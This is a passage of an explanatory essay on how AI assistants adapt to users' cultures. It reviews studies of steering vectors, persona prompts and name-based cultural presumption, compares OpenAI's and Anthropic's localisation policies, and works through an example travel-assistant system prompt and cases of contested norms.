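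On multiple-choice questions, the best version raised average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Indonesia and 0.4 for the Arab world. Some models got much worse. One version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.3% to 43.7% on the Arab questions when given English statements. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* comes closest to the missing test, and in it, norms written without survey data helped only slightly.

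Stories improved more, with ratings of how well Llama 3.1 8B's English stories reflected Egyptian culture rising from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10 when the prompt included a chain. By contrast, retrieval made no measurable difference in the story experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues. A chain describes how an event unfolds, which may be more useful for writing a story than a list of dishes. But only two people rated each story, and the models were small.

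### Moving one value moves another

Steering is also imprecise when the target is a value. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) wrote 600 dilemmas based on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. They measured the probability the model assigned to each choice, then built steering vectors from the difference between its internal states for opposite choices.

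They tested three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. A vector meant to move a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other:

entanglement = movement on the other axis / movement on the intended axis

The average was between 0.72 and 0.81, so a model that moved one unit toward secular values also moved about three-quarters of a unit away from survival values and toward self-expression. That makes it hard to represent a society that is secular but puts security first.

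Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated among countries, at 0.474. If both axes were measured in standard deviations, a one-unit shift on one would predict a shift of about 0.47 on the other, so the models may exaggerate a real connection. This comparison is rough because the scales may differ. Adding a country profile to the prompt reduced Llama's figure from 0.72 to 0.53.

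That profile, which described a country's average survey answers in words, also moved the models closer to the human data than the prompt "You are a person living in Vietnam" did. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models already had the relevant information and that the longer prompt made it more accessible. But the profile appears to include the country's answers on the same topics as the dilemmas, so it could have supplied the information itself.

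### What a prompt can select

There is also a theoretical reason to expect limits. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a mixture of many ways of continuing a text. A prompt changes the weight of each one, *k*:

*p*(*k* | prompt) ∝ *p*(prompt | *k*) × *p*(*k*)

Suppose a model assigns a weight of 0.90 to American ways of answering, 0.10 to Ghanaian ways, and 0 to those of an undocumented community. If a prompt is 50 times more likely to appear in Ghanaian text than in American text, the Ghanaian weight rises to 5 / (5 + 0.9), or about 0.85. No prompt can raise the undocumented community's weight, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

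Genewein and colleagues tested the theory with small networks trained on sequences of coin flips. A tuned prefix could adapt a network to a coin with a fixed bias of 0.2. When half the sequences came from that coin and half from a coin with a bias of 0.8, a prefix couldn't fully adapt the network, but changing its parameters could. A country divided into two camps may pose a similar problem for a single persona. Coin flips are very different from culture, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as truly new for the largest models.

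The theory doesn't rule out retrieval. Models learn in training to read a passage and use it to answer a question, so using a new fact in the prompt doesn't require a new way of responding.

### Where a persona prompt has little to draw on

A persona prompt can draw on the least knowledge when a community rarely appears in the training text, and the community's country is a poor guide to how well it is covered. Models did well on India in the steering experiments, but Bhagat and colleagues found that stories set in lesser-known Indian places contained about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in major cities. Cultural and factual errors increased, while logical errors showed no clear trend, as one would expect if the models had learned less about those places. A large population doesn't guarantee good coverage either, since Igbo is poorly covered despite having about 30 million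 speakers.

Adding detail to the persona doesn't fill such gaps. Uzor and colleagues tried ten Igbo personas, including a professor and a widow, on the multiple-choice questions. The personas helped some models and harmed others, and none helped consistently. A persona may even make answers worse by requiring local detail that the model lacks, which the model then invents or borrows from a neighbouring culture.

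Text added to a prompt can supply a missing fact, a norm or a recent change, but partial information may not be enough. *CultureScope* (2025) found that incomplete cultural knowledge in the prompt could lower a model's performance, and that the amount needed to improve it varied between models.

Added text also can't replace the ability to use a language. Llama 3 8B's written answers to the Igbo questions scored 3.0 out of 8 in English and 0.1 in Igbo, where they often broke down into repetition or nonsense. A correct norm in the prompt would not have fixed that. A search can't find a custom that nobody has written down, so to serve a community with a mainly oral tradition, a developer would first have to collect its norms from the people who follow them.

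## How should a deployed assistant decide which culture applies?

An assistant should mostly go by what users say about their situation, and ask when the answer depends on something they haven't said. Researchers choose the country in an experiment, but a deployed assistant has to infer it or ask. The evidence so far suggests that a user's name or language is a poor basis for inferring it.

The assistant also has to work out whose culture matters. The traveller in Tehran might be a Korean who lives in Canada and writes in English, but the hosts' manners apply at dinner. The place and the people involved usually matter more than the user's background for advice on conduct, but less for advice on a birthday menu or a baby's name.

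### What a wrong guess costs

A system prompt can tell the model to use several cues. Each can mislead it about a migrant, a member of a minority or a dissenter, as in these invented cases.

| Cue | The request | What a wrong guess does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated country | A Christian in Egypt mentions the country and asks for help planning a wedding | The plan assumes a Muslim ceremony, so the user has to explain a minority's customs before getting any help |
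| Location | A Nigerian student in Warsaw asks how to address an older relative in a letter | The advice follows Polish etiquette, and the letter offends the relative |
| Language | A Russian speaker from Latvia asks which public holidays are coming up | The list is Russia's, as if Russian speakers had no place in Latvia |
| Name | A man called Mohammed, who has left Islam, asks for lunch ideas during Ramadan | The answer is about fasting and treats him as a believer |
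| Earlier conversation | A woman who once asked about her family's religious rules, because she rejects them, asks for dating advice | The advice assumes she follows the rules, and on a shared account it could reveal her earlier questions |

One more message is usually enough to correct a list of holidays. Nothing undoes a disclosure to relatives.

### Stated country and location

A stated country is the most dependable of these cues. In *Prompt and Prejudice*, a Princeton senior thesis, Rajesh (2026) tested eight models on eight countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map. When no country was named, the models occupied a much smaller area of the map than the countries do. Naming a country often moved a model closer to that country's people, but the effect varied widely across models and countries.

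A shorter distance also didn't always mean that the model had moved in the right direction. Suppose a country lies 4 units to the left of a model's default position. If the prompt moves the model 1 unit left and 2 units up, the distance falls to √(3² + 2²) = 3.6, although most of the movement was along the wrong axis. If the prompt moves it 9 units left, the direction is exactly right, but the model overshoots and the distance rises to 5.

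Names alone also changed the answers in Rajesh's experiments, but less reliably than stating the country did, and the two effects were unrelated. A model that responds well to "I'm in Jordan" may therefore respond badly to a Jordanian name.

Even a stated country doesn't tell the assistant a user's religion, region or class, which vary widely within a country. It may not establish the user's nationality or cultural identity either. When Yao and colleagues recruited participants, they asked which culture each person identified with most and, separately, which culture the person's family identified with most. A child of migrants may give two different answers, and a profile with a single "culture" field can't record both.

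A device's location is a good guide to which emergency numbers, prices and laws apply, but it doesn't show how long someone has been in a place or whether their question is about that place.

### Language

Many people don't use AI in their own language. The AI company Cohere surveyed 81 users from more than 22 countries, and 89.5% of those whose main language wasn't English said they switched from their main language to another, usually English. They did so mainly to get better answers, according to Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). One participant needed the average cost of a wedding in Egypt but asked in English, which gave no hint of the country, and got figures that bore no relation to Egypt.

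Cohere recruited through social media and research communities, and half the participants worked in technology or engineering, so 89.5% is probably too high for users in general. But language is a weak cue to culture as long as the habit is common.

The language of a prompt affects which culture a model's answer reflects, whether or not the developer wants it to. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* reports that the same prompt gets culturally distinct answers in different languages, for example in how far they treat people as independent or interdependent. A developer who doesn't specify a cultural setting in the system prompt may thus let the language decide it. The language of the reply is a separate and easier choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a default of replying in the user's language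 rather than the developer's.

### Names

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested whether a user's first name leads models to favour a particular culture. They took 30 popular names from each of 30 countries and put "My name is [name]" in the system prompt. They asked four small and medium-sized open models for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. A judge model checked whether each answer favoured a particular culture, and its judgements were right for about 95% of a sample of 300 answers that two people had labelled.

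presumption = share of answers favouring the name's culture − the same share with no name given

For Llama 3.1 8B, this was around 0.4 to 0.5 with Korean and Russian names. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models favoured the matching culture less often than they did with no name. The average effect was much smaller than the effect for Korean names. On questions about clothing, the share of answers that favoured the matching culture rose from 7.1% to 12.1%, so most answers still did not favour it. A minority of names caused much of the effect, and the word "tradition" in a question made it stronger.

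Names shared by several countries are the clearest problem. Answers to "Juan" favoured Mexico 13.9% of the time and Peru 2.95%, so a Peruvian Juan would get Mexican suggestions nearly five times as often as Peruvian ones. For "James", the figures were 12.15% for the United States and 0.58% for Canada.

These percentages measure how often a model presumes a culture, not how often it is wrong. Someone with a Korean name may welcome Korean suggestions, and the study had no real users to ask. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. But names are hard to keep out of a product. Pawar and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI analysis that found the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory.

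Indirect cues other than names can also bias a model's answers. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) used culturally associated characteristics, instead of names, to suggest a person's region, religion or caste. For some of its 11 models, it reports over six times as much bias on ambiguous questions when the prompt implied the group as when it stated the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that the choice of cue can change what a study concludes. A developer should therefore test a product with the cues it will receive in use.

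### Earlier conversation

Earlier messages can contain much better evidence than a name, because users may have described their own lives. But they may also have been asking on a friend's behalf or arguing with a view they reject. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since August Claude has kept topics such as health or beliefs out of its memory unless the user opts in, and users can edit or delete what it remembers. This reduces the risk for someone who has left a religion, but a believer who hasn't opted in may have to explain the same dietary rules in every conversation.

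### When is it worth asking?

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. The exercise is mainly about possible harm, but it works for culture as well. Suppose 1,000 users called Maryam ask what to wear to a wedding, and 700 of them are going to an Iranian one. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, asking is better when

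(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a guess has a probability *p* of 0.7 of being right, asking is better only when a wrong guess is more than 3.3 times as bad as an extra question. This calculation understates the harm of guessing because it treats errors as random. The 300 users in every 1,000 who get a wrong guess will include most of those named Maryam whose families have emigrated, and they will get the wrong answer again next time.

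Often the assistant can answer immediately and state its assumption, for instance that the wedding is in Iran. Pawar and colleagues recommend this kind of openness because it lets users correct mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company intends its models to behave, tells models to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the inconvenience of asking. Leaving the assumption unstated is the worst option, because the user may never learn that the advice was meant for somebody else.

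### What developers allow to change

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, starting with its fixed rules, then its system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally "guidelines", which context can override without an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT, localisation can override only the guidelines, except where it is needed to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention localisation among the changes in the August 2026 update of the Model Spec.

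Anthropic separates defaults, which developers and users can adjust, from hard constraints, which nobody can.

| | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Anthropic, for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | Language, tone and other guideline-level defaults; content that local law restricts | Reply language, balance on controversial topics and other defaults, within Anthropic's policies |
| Fixed | The substance and balance of facts; bans on enabling persecution or mass surveillance | Seven hard constraints, including bans on serious help with weapons of mass destruction or illegitimate seizures of absolute control |

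OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) calls for AI that reflects "cultural norms and values", but limits localisation in ChatGPT to language and tone. These positions are a little hard to reconcile, because telling the traveller to decline the first offer of food changes the substance of the advice. The document probably means that any version of ChatGPT may describe Iranian manners, but an Iranian version must not give a different account of the same facts.

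Outside ChatGPT, OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same localisation principle but doesn't require it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps, but according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), updates to them don't apply to the API, the service other developers build on, so those developers have to write their own cultural instructions.

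The choice of culture matters more in national versions because the customer may be a government. OpenAI offers governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, and it is piloting a version for students in Estonia with local curricula and teaching methods. It is also reportedly working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version fitted to the dialect, culture and laws of the United Arab Emirates (eWeek, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, 2026).

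A government's idea of the national culture may leave out the people who disagree with it. OpenAI promises that when the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected response will state the type of information removed and the reason. A dissident would then know what type of information is missing, but not the information itself. The company also promises, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

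Few field tests with real users seem to exist. OpenAI's announcement of the Estonian pilot gives no results. In Cohere's survey, 63% of participants said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, but it didn't compare ways of adapting an assistant. A useful trial would randomly assign users to an assistant that guesses their culture, one that asks about it, or one that does neither. It would report corrections and complaints separately for migrants and minorities, because an overall average would hide their experience.

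### A system prompt, line by line

Here is a possible system prompt for a travel assistant in Iran. The wording, date and interviews are invented.

| Line | Evidence behind it | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| "You help foreign visitors in Iran. Reply in the language they write in." | Rajesh found a stated country more reliable than a name. The line assigns no Iranian persona, which could invite caricature. | Whether stating the setting gives better advice than a persona |
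| "Note from interviews with hosts in Tehran, May 2026: a dinner guest usually declines more food at first, then accepts." | In NormAd, supplying the exact norm removed most of the errors. | Whether the date and source affect the answer |
| "This describes many family dinners, not all. Ignore it where it doesn't fit." | People within a country differ, and irrelevant norms made advice worse in the NORMCRAFT experiment. | Whether the warning prevents this |
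| "Don't infer nationality or religion from a name, language or location. If the advice depends on the place or the company, ask one short question." | Pawar and colleagues found that models tie shared names to one dominant country. | Whether models obey, and how many questions users will put up with |
| "Don't rely on national stereotypes." | In *StereoTales*, an explicit prohibition reduced harmful associations in stories. | Whether advice keeps its useful local detail |
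| "If users say how they want to behave, help them do it, and mention likely reactions briefly." | OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', so this permission has to come from the developer. | Whether users feel freer to ignore the norm |

Nobody has tested the six lines together either.

The note about dinner describes what guests do and doesn't tell the assistant to recommend it. Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, text from a web search has no authority by default, so a model should treat a retrieved norm as information. If a developer writes "tell guests to decline the first offer" in the system prompt, the norm becomes an instruction that outranks the user's wishes. Because the note only describes the custom, the assistant can help a traveller who needs to eat now for medical reasons accept the first offer politely.

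A developer can easily test the line about names by sending the same question under the names Maryam, James and Jun and checking that the advice stays the same.

### Follow the norm, describe it or decline?

Some norms have much more serious consequences for a person than norms about second helpings of food. Suppose a woman's relatives expect her to leave her job when she marries. She asks an assistant how to keep the job without losing her family, and her brother asks it how to make her resign.

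The case for following local norms is that users have to live among the people who hold them. A woman who defies her relatives may lose their help with money or children, and the developer would not suffer the consequences. An assistant that dismissed local norms would also put its developer's values in place of the community's.

But the people a norm governs may never have agreed to it. Perceived norms can also lag behind private views, so an assistant that always followed perceived norms could keep pressing families to follow a norm they no longer care about.

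On contested moral questions, OpenAI's default is that its models should describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. In its example about the *jirga*, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions criticism of some rulings on human rights grounds. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them. This approach respects people on both sides, but somebody still chooses which criticisms to include. A description alone also wouldn't help the woman plan a difficult conversation.

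Refusing protects people when a request aims to coerce someone, but a broad rule against sensitive topics would silence dissenters. One test case in *AdaCultureSafe* asks a model to argue that giving Korean names symbolic meanings limits individual freedom. The model complies, and the paper uses its reply as the "before" example for a method of making answers more respectful. But the person asking could easily be a Korean who dislikes the custom. OpenAI warns that refusing to discuss a polarising subject implicitly endorses the status quo.

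Considering who bears the burden of a norm seems a better guide than considering whether the norm is local. The woman is asking about her own life, and Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices about matters within their purview. The assistant can explain what her relatives are likely to expect and then help her keep the job. Her brother's request is also about her life, so his right to make his own choices doesn't cover it. The assistant could help him tell her honestly why he is worried, but it should decline to help him threaten or deceive her.

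It is harder to decide when a norm is so harmful that describing it neutrally is wrong. OpenAI's models should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong, which hardly anyone disputes. Unequal inheritance and arranged marriage divide people within the same country and sometimes the same family. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics isn't fully neutral between moral positions. Developers have to decide which norms are that harmful, and if they consult only a government or a survey of the majority, they will hear little from the people a norm burdens most.
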